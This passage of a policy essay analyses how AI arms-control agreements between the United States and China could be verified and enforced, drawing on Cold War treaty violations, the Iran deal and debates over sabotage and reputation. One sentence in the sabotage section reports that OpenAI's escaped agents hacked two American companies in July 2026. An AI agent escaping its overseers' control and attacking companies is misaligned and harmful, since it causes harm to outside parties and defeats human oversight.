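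He also wants a panel of experts, trusted by both sides, to test claims that a treaty can't be verified. An opponent can always imagine some way to cheat and declare the whole agreement unverifiable, as opponents of a full nuclear test ban did with explosions in underground cavities. The panel could test how serious each weakness was and publish its conclusions and margins of error while keeping its methods secret. Opponents would then find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

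Both remedies depend on joint testing before negotiators fix their positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its work took two decades, but Daley wants an AI version to work in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial or separate national exercises. He expects these steps to slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

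### Promises that leave no trace in a data centre

None of this would help much with the promises that Washington and Beijing have actually made about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and other military decisions, because a power meter can't show who decided to fire a missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. No instrument can yet predict from an AI system's workings how it will behave in a crisis.

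Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. These weapons are mobile, and armies will not want foreigners to examine them. Many also need only a small model, which a state could train with far less computation than any likely threshold.

A weapon could in principle keep a tamper-proof record of each decision and of who approved it. But to let a rival check this record, a state would have to reveal how its forces choose targets, which it would be very reluctant to do. The rival also could not tell from the record whether the person who approved a decision had time to think about it.

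## What happens when a violation is discovered?

The risk of detection restrains a government only if it expects others to act on the evidence. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in the January 1961 article "After Detection—What?". American officials were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting how to respond to a violation once they found it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that even a high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

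Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that state A always ends the deal when it catches state B arming, so it leaves out this problem. In the earlier example, where B gains 4 from arming, the deal held if A caught at least 62% of failed attempts. If B expected A to act on only half of the breaches it discovered, the deal would fail even if A discovered all of them.

### Why the injured state may do little

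Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, covers four possible consequences of detection. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may respond politically, rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator.

Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He also expected political responses to fade, since the injured government might not want to spoil its other plans over a past breach. If the injured state responded by rebuilding, he thought a cheat would see the outcome as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it would get ahead if nobody noticed and only be back where it started if somebody did.

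Going back to a race is too weak a punishment only for a state that gets little from the agreement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it cuts the cheat's payoff from 3 a year to 1. But suppose the agreement is worth only 1.2 a year to the cheat. At *d* = 0.9, honesty is then worth 12, and one year of cheating followed by a permanent race is worth 14. To deter this state, its rival would have to arm heavily enough to leave it worse off than before the agreement. If the race then gave the cheat only 0.5 a year, cheating would be worth 9.5, less than the 12 from honesty. Iklé called arming more heavily a "double sacrifice" for the injured side, which has to pay for the extra arms and accept the risk of a fiercer arms race.

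Every possible response costs the injured state something:

| Response | Cost to the state that uses it |
|---|---|
| Private complaint | Little money, but it may reveal intelligence sources and give the violator time |
| Treaty commission | Delay, since the accused state sits on the commission too |
| Matching the breach | Loss of whatever the broken rule provided, such as data or inspections |
| Sanctions | Lost trade, and the effort of persuading other countries to join |
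| Withdrawal | The violator is free of the limits as well |
| Force | Deaths, a possible war, and often the end of inspections |

Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé didn't foresee. In a treaty with many members, a breach may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian members in Iraq's. Other governments have also learned to doubt American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts suspects that some governments dispute the evidence because arguing about it is easier than imposing penalties.

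### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American intelligence discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, a year or two after building began. The ABM Treaty required each country to place its early-warning radars at its edge, facing outward, because a large one inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. These radars took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide. One of the two main buildings at Krasnoyarsk was over 80 metres tall.

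Soviet officials said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. Even critics of Reagan's arms control policy found this unconvincing, since the radar pointed towards the horizon. Former Soviet officials later gave a different explanation, which Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) report in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. They said the legal site, at Norilsk in the far north, was on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. The leadership knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and expected the Americans to see it, but thought they would treat it as a technicality. If this account is right, better detection would not have prevented the breach.

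The United States took its complaint to the treaty's joint commission, which failed to resolve it. From 1985 ministers and presidents dealt with it directly. Moscow offered to stop building the radar if the Americans stopped work on their radars in Greenland and Britain. Later it offered to remove the equipment if they promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington rejected each offer and kept asking for demolition. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to demolish the radar without conditions, and the next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was a "clear violation". By early 1993 demolition had reduced the larger building from nineteen storeys to five.

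The United States secured the Soviet radar's demolition with very little punishment. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the unratified SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations in general, but he ordered no response to the radar in particular. In March 1987 his administration called compliance "an essential prerequisite" for new agreements, yet nine months later it signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. The United States did hold back START, at least until Moscow had promised to demolish the radar. Koch and colleagues credit steady American pressure and Gorbachev's wish for better relations, and they concede that Moscow might have held out longer under another leader.

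### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of how Russia developed one anyway. The treaty let a state test a missile at these ranges from a fixed launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew its new cruise missile, the 9M729, well past 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

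Russia began testing the 9M729 missile in the late 2000s, some years after inspections under the INF Treaty had ended. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. NTI (2019), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, records that Russia responded the same month by claiming that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. Russia denied that the 9M729 existed until the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said that its range was legal. According to the White House, nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings changed nothing. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

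War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* attributes the weak response partly to the United States' inability to share evidence that might expose its sources. A radar 80 metres tall had posed no such problem, and members of Congress had even visited it. NATO's members eventually endorsed the American finding, but only when the United States was already withdrawing from the treaty.

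In 2014 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for the United States to stay in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and improve its ability to detect and track cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, so that Russia would gain less from having them. This was a middle course between complaining and withdrawing. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. He gave formal notice in February 2019, and the United States left that August.

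The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty partly because of Russia's breach and partly because of China, which had never joined and had built a large force of the banned missiles that many American officials wanted to match. Withdrawal denied Russia the advantage of being the only one of the two with such missiles, but it also allowed Russia to build them openly. In 2021 the United States tested a new missile beyond the old 500-kilometre limit, and Russia has since added more types of its own and dropped the voluntary moratorium it had declared after the treaty ended, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports. Neither country now accepts any limit on this class of weapon.

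### Syria and North Korea

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out by mid-2014. By then Syrian forces had started dropping chlorine from helicopters. In April 2017 they used sarin again, so the government had either hidden some or made more.

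The chemical attacks in Syria were discovered quickly because there were victims to examine, but states were slow to agree on a response. Investigators from the United Nations and the convention's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government, and in late 2017 its ally Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, three more sites in 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after that, though President Assad was also winning the war and had less need for such attacks. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks. Inspectors had no real prospect of a full account until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

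In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium didn't match its declaration, and they asked to see two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 North Korea responded by giving the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it ran out. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the deal, said sanctions played an important part in changing North Korea's position (Roberts).

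The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty at once, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them after later tests, but North Korea already had a nuclear weapon.

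The Carnegie Endowment has proposed closing this route by having the Security Council rule in advance that a state leaving the treaty may no longer use nuclear materials, plants or technology that it got from other countries. A country that depends on imports would then lose more by leaving. The rule would have less effect on a country that built its own plants and doesn't fear further isolation, which is largely true of North Korea.

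### New START: a suspension and an expiry

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia committed the main breach openly, so nobody had to discover it. Inspections had stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to let them start again in 2022. In February 2023 Putin announced on television that Russia was suspending its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the limits on numbers but would not provide data or admit inspectors. The treaty has no clause that permits suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid.

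The United States responded in kind to Russia's breach of the New START treaty. By June 2023 it had stopped sharing its own detailed data and notifications and had revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and it said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. This cautious response may have helped to preserve the treaty's limits on weapon numbers for three more years. The State Department judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but saw no large build-up. The response did not bring back inspections, apparently because Russia didn't value American data enough to end its protest, and the United States also went without Russian data.

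New START expired in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits for a time if the United States did the same. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned this down, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. In a podcast episode that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

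The six months ended in August without talks. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The Shenzhen declaration set no timetable for its dialogue on nuclear risks, and Reuters noted that the three leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, so the two largest nuclear arsenals have no agreed limits.

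### Why one breach was repaired

| Case | From breach to discovery | What followed | Did compliance return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1–2 years | Six years of complaints and pressure | Yes |
| 9M729 missile | About 5 years | Six years of complaints, then withdrawal | No |
| Syrian chemical attacks | Days or weeks | Air strikes; loss of vote after seven years | Not under Assad |
| North Korean plutonium | 1–3 years | A paid freeze, then sanctions | In part, 1994–2002 |
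| New START suspension | None: Russia announced it | The United States matched the breach within months | No |

Fast discovery wasn't enough to get violations corrected, since the ones discovered soonest, in Syria and under New START, were not. The severity of the punishment doesn't explain which violations were corrected either. Syria was bombed and North Korea was sanctioned for years, while the Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for its radar.

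Koch and colleagues put most weight on which side cared more. They find that in Iraq, North Korea and Germany after 1919, unlike in the Krasnoyarsk case, the violator generally wanted its weapons more than the enforcers wanted compliance. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il thought their survival was at stake, and by 1927 Britain and France were tired of policing Germany. But Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, and the half-built Krasnoyarsk radar was a small thing to give up for them. Russia's leaders in 2018 wanted the 9M729, and no one offered a larger bargain that might have changed their minds.

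The injured state's aims also mattered. For six years Washington made the same specific demand, which Moscow could meet and American satellites could confirm. In 2018 Washington had its own reasons for wanting to leave the INF Treaty, so it had less incentive to try to save it.

The radar was also unfinished. Because it took so long to build, six years of argument did not harm US security, and the Soviet Union never benefited from its breach. By contrast, the 9M729 was ready for use well before the diplomacy ended, and North Korea used the delay in its own case to make a bomb.

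Koch and colleagues also suggest that two-party agreements are easier to enforce, because Krasnoyarsk was both their only success and their only purely bilateral case. This suggestion looks weaker now, since the INF Treaty and New START were both in effect contests between Washington and Moscow, and both have ended. They also acknowledge that they studied only violations, so their study can't include breaches that fear of a response prevented. With only one success to study, nobody can say how much of it was due to American persistence and how much to Gorbachev.

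### Penalties under an AI agreement

An AI agreement would need faster procedures than any of these treaties had. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. These graduated responses partly address Iklé's worry, because an injured state is more likely to impose a small penalty than a ruinous one.

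The council is the weak point because it could order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could presumably block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts with full access to the coalition's data. But if one accused the other, the result would be complaints between two governments, as with the INF Treaty.

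At the rate used earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours, and could do seventeen times that much computation in the five days before the explanation was due. Nobody knows whether a model trained with that much computation would be dangerous. But penalties that took six years to work in the radar case might come too late here, and taking away the chips afterwards wouldn't remove copies of the model.

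Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to step in. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter warning time.

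A milder penalty is to cut off the violator's supply of new chips, which the United States could do quickly with its allies. But Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a penalty that a state suffers anyway gives it no reason to comply. To make chips a reward for compliance, the United States would first have to sell China more of them, which would leave it with less warning if the agreement failed. China would also have reason to be cautious, because relying on American chips would make it easier to punish.

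The draft's exit clause responds to North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. A government that had decided to race would probably ignore them, and one that was merely cautious might refuse to sign an agreement it could never leave with its industry intact. The terms could still provide an early and unmistakable warning if a state refused to hand over its chips.

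### Force and sabotage

The draft authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort against anyone, member or not, who is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The state that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that writing these rules down makes the threat clearer and misuse harder.

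Their precedents are discouraging. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, but Koch and colleagues judge that operation counterproductive, and UN inspectors were out of the country for almost four years afterwards. They also cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks. In both cases the attackers did some damage but lost much of their ability to monitor what remained. Neither target could hit back with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. It would be hard to rely on a clause in which Beijing promises not to be provoked by an attack on its data centres.

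*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes to deter bids for dominance without a treaty. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead would regard this as a threat to its survival and sabotage the rival's project. It might first spy and secretly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state can expect this response, none should try to gain such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

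The idea is attractive because it doesn't require trust or a signed agreement, and it addresses the danger that a permanent lead would make ordinary retaliation useless. Data centres are also large, fixed and easy to damage.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a state that sabotages a rival's AI project has to strike first, based on intelligence about what the rival's computers might soon produce. There is no clear sign that ordinary commercial development has become a bid for dominance. If the last stage takes weeks, a government that waits for certainty may be too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. The victim would also have to guess who was responsible and how far the attacker meant to go. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked two American companies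 in July 2026 without any government's order, and a similar accident that crossed a border during a crisis could easily look like sabotage.

The damage from sabotage or a military strike may not last. A developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere, spread its training over many sites or put the most important sites underground. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons programme. The American and Israeli computer worm Stuxnet wrecked many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed far more.

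The threat of sabotage also makes verification harder. An agreement that requires each state to declare its data centres gives its rival a list of targets, which was Moscow's objection to Open Skies in 1955. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that vulnerability makes their system stable, but a government that feared attack would still have good reason to leave its most important site off the list.

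## Does a state's reputation for keeping promises restrain it?

A state's reputation is what others expect of its future conduct, given its past conduct. If a state breaks an agreement, even governments it never harmed may ask for more in return the next time it wants something, or refuse to deal with it at all. That prospect would be a useful restraint on AI development, because the injured state may be unable to retaliate in time or may not dare to. Scholars disagree about how much governments will give up to protect their reputations.

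### The price of a bad name

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains how this could work even for a government that cares only about its own interests. A good reputation is valuable because other states will concede more in return for a promise they believe. They judge a state by how much it will give up to keep its word. Say they expect a trusted state to comply as long as complying costs it no more than 10, and a distrusted one as long as it costs no more than 4. (Guzman uses letters, and these numbers are only an illustration.)

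| Cost of complying | Others expect a trusted state to | Others expect a distrusted state to | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Comply | Comply | A breach by either |
| 7 | Comply | Cheat | A breach by the trusted state, or compliance by the distrusted one |
| 15 | Cheat | Cheat | Compliance by either |

A state's reputation doesn't change when it does what everyone expected. In Guzman's example, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Similarly, the United States and China earn little by keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, since neither had planned to do otherwise. When the temptation to break an agreement is large enough, a breach surprises nobody, so the state that cheats loses no trust. This would be true of a limit on AI if governments believed that breaking it could bring a decisive military lead.

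Even a surprising breach hurts a state only if other governments notice it, blame the state's character rather than its circumstances, and can offer future deals that the state wants. A government that can't enforce an environmental treaty because of a civil war has a good excuse. A trusted state might gain 5 by breaking a trade rule. If there is a 90% chance that others notice, an 80% chance that they then stop trusting it, and the deals it would lose are worth 10, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2, so it complies. A secret weapon might bring a gain of 8, with a 30% chance of discovery and a 50% chance that others accept the excuse that a rival left it no choice. The expected loss is then only 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5. Even if discovery were certain, the expected loss would be 5, and the state would still cheat.

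Guzman accepts that other concerns outweigh reputation more often in national security than in trade. He claims only that reputation makes compliance somewhat more likely, which can be decisive when the other considerations are closely balanced. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that scholars overlook some of the harm a state suffers when it damages its reputation. Exclusion from future treaties may not deter a state that wants a weapon, but other states also learn from a breach that the state lacks restraint and may be a threat to them. They might arm against it, which would harm it more than being left out of a treaty.

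### One reputation or several?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has no single reputation. States keep some treaties much better than others, and Downs and Jones found almost no examples of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in all the others.

On one view, other governments consider why a state broke its promise. A government that raises tariffs in a recession gives its partners reason to doubt its other trade promises, but not its promises about weapons. By this reasoning, a breach damages trust only in agreements that the same kind of pressure could lead the state to break, and only if the state values them no more than the one it broke. A state that cheats on an agreement it values highly will presumably cheat on lesser ones too, but it may break a minor fishing agreement and still keep a military alliance.

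Guzman replies that separate reputations can make a state more careful in some fields. If only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each breach there does more damage. But a state that expects few future agreements in a field has little reason to protect its reputation in that field. Washington and Beijing are close to this position in arms control, where they have hardly any agreements to lose.

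Rivals are often advised to build trust with small promises first, and Downs and Jones agree that states test new partners this way. They also describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player earns trust while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high. A clean record of reporting AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence that a government would obey a ban on large training runs.

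### What markets and allies remember

The best statistical evidence that reputation restrains governments comes from finance. The International Monetary Fund neither directly rewards countries for accepting Article VIII, its rule against payment restrictions, nor punishes them for staying out, so Simmons attributed the rule's effect on governments to reputation. Von Stein cut Simmons's estimate of that effect from 27 percentage points to 13.

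In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins answered by trying to match 66 signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

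They also found that the gap between the two earlier estimates came mostly from how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restriction, and little from selection. When they put von Stein's method for this into Simmons's model, her estimate fell to about 12 points without any correction for selection. Matching can't rule out a hidden difference in political will, although Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture it with indicators such as membership of the world trade system. The promise probably restrains governments, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Investors can also see a payment restriction soon after a government imposes it, whereas an AI training run can be hidden.

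Alliances are closer to arms control, because a broken promise can endanger a country's security. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reports Douglas Gibler's finding that governments that break an alliance are much less likely to form new ones for the rest of their time in office. Research described in War on the Rocks found that states that honour their alliances get better terms in later ones. Guzman's account predicts both findings, though a government that drops one ally may also form fewer new alliances because it wants fewer allies. The prospect of such losses does not always restrain states. Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found that about 34% of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. The risk more than doubled when a member's power or political institutions had changed greatly, or when a member had formed a new alliance with an outsider.

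### Do rivals look at the past?

An AI agreement between the United States and China would bind rivals, who may judge each other differently than allies do. Most research on rivals examines their reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to risk war, rather than for keeping promises.

Jonathan Mercer argued from psychology that leaders attribute an enemy's retreat to its circumstances but its firmness to its character. If leaders judge promises in the same way, they will think that a rival that complies had no choice and that one that cheats showed its true nature. Cheating would then damage a state's reputation with its rival, but complying would hardly ever improve it.

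Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s. He found that they believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it favoured Germany, regardless of whether Britain and France had kept their earlier promises.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that studies of leaders' discussions during a crisis look too late to find the effects of reputation. By then, leaders have already used an opponent's past to judge how much it cares about the issue, and their discussions focus on the newest information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it wouldn't fight for colonial territory. Historians would miss this if they read only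 the records of the crisis.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested which countries get challenged, using data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. After allowing for the balance of power, alliances, distance and how often a country got into disputes, they found that a country that had given way without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't done so for ten years. The increase fell to about 60% when they left out challenges from the country it had yielded to. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, but yielding over other matters had no clear effect on territorial challenges. This fits Downs and Jones's view that reputations are fairly narrow. A country's reputation for yielding persisted after a change of leader.

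A critic replied in War on the Rocks that these models may not measure resolve. The critic added that Saddam Hussein defied an American threat he believed, so a credible threat doesn't guarantee obedience. The statistics still make it hard to argue that governments ignore each other's past behaviour. But a country that yields may simply be weak in ways the data don't capture. And none of this shows that breaking a treaty has the same effect as backing down.

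Press also noticed that leaders who ignore an enemy's record still take care of their own, because they assume the enemy is studying it (quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*). If Press is right, concern for reputation could restrain a government even when its rival isn't paying attention.

### Would voters punish a broken promise?

Leaders may also worry about their reputation at home. Michael Tomz ran survey experiments in which he told some people, but not others, that a policy would violate international law. Those he told were much more likely to oppose it. Simmons considers this useful evidence for an effect that scholars had mostly asserted, but warns that survey answers don't translate easily into pressure at elections. In Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiment on trade, learning that a policy would break an agreement mainly affected people who had no strong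 prior view on trade.

The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal was a real-world test of whether voters punish a president for breaking a promise. In a CNN poll just before the exit, 63% of Americans wanted to stay in the deal and 29% wanted to leave. President Trump left, and his approval rating hardly moved. Many of the people who objected already opposed him, and few voters choose a president based on a nuclear agreement. Voters' dislike of broken promises might help explain Morrow's finding that ratification matters more for democracies. But it gives a president little reason to keep a promise that his own supporters dislike, and Xi Jinping doesn't have to face voters.

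### The 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking

China and the United States have already relied on a promise, without inspectors or agreed penalties, to limit the use of a secret technology. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They did not rule out ordinary spying on governments and armies. They also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold ministerial talks twice a year.

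Private security firms could check part of this, because companies hire them to investigate break-ins. In June 2016 the American firm FireEye reported on 72 groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The intrusions it saw had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Some groups may also have become better at hiding.

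The threat of American sanctions explains the timing of China's September 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial gain much better than concern for its good name. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers and the firms that profited from them. At the end of August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and within two weeks Xi had sent his security chief to Washington to negotiate. Downs and Jones would call this coercion, since Washington was threatening to hurt China, not deciding how far to trust it.

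China's compliance didn't last, and may never have been complete. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. The prosecutors dated part of the campaign to 2014, so at least one group had apparently kept hacking throughout. China denied the charges.

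By then Washington had imposed tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, partly over technology theft, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking its word. Reputation may have played some part, since Xi repeated the promise to Britain and the G20 within two months, which he didn't need to do if he cared only about American sanctions. But those promises didn't stop the hacking either.

### The American exit from the Iran deal

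Under another 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors, and the United States, China and other powers lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them step by step.

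Iran had reason to expect that the United States might leave the nuclear deal, which was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". On Guzman's reasoning, if Iran's leaders had fully believed that warning, Trump's withdrawal would have taught them little about how reliably the United States keeps its promises.

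After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran demanded more before it would trust another American promise. When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden's negotiators answered that no president could legally give one. Iran also reportedly wanted to store its newer centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if Washington left. The talks failed for other reasons too, including an IAEA investigation into unexplained uranium traces and the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as terrorists. Iran also had a stronger bargaining position because it was now enriching uranium to 60%, compared with 3.67% under the deal. Lost trust made an agreement harder to reach, but nobody can say that it alone prevented one. The Israeli and American strikes of June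 2025 began two days before the next round of a later set of talks, which must have deepened the distrust.

The damage elsewhere was harder to see. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore five weeks after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, and America's allies stayed in their alliances. That supports Downs and Jones, but by their own test the exit should have done more harm than most breaches. It happened because one president had replaced another, and the same thing could undo any promise that rests on a president's word, including every American promise to China on AI.

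A treaty would be a somewhat stronger commitment than an executive agreement. Simmons cites Lisa Martin's finding that presidents tend to choose treaties over executive agreements for their most valuable deals. Martin argues that treaties reassure other countries because they are hard to get through the Senate. But Trump also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved, by giving the required notice.

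### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI agreement would bind only the United States. They say China wants one because it "intends to cheat". American courts and agencies would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They think inspectors could do little about cheating, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a cyberattack. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud services and expertise instead of negotiating.

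The point about incentives is serious. A state that is behind gains more from a limit that only its rival keeps, and a government that controls its courts and press can hide a breach more easily. But Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence about what China intends. Their arms control cases are Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, which is a failure of enforcement more than of trust. The Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban but destroyed missiles as the INF Treaty required.

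For China itself, they cite its conduct under trade agreements. Downs and Jones would expect a trade record to be a poor guide to how a state would treat a weapons treaty. But an AI limit would also restrain an industry that Beijing wants to promote, so the trade record is more relevant here than it would be for missiles. That record is poor in places. In a 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy large amounts of American goods and services over two years, and the economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought about 58% of what it had promised. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

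China's record of keeping security promises is mixed. At the same 2015 appearance where he made the cyber promise, Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years it had reportedly placed missiles there, which it described as defensive. China accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it says it has not tested since. In February 2026 American officials accused it of a secret test in 2020, which it denies.

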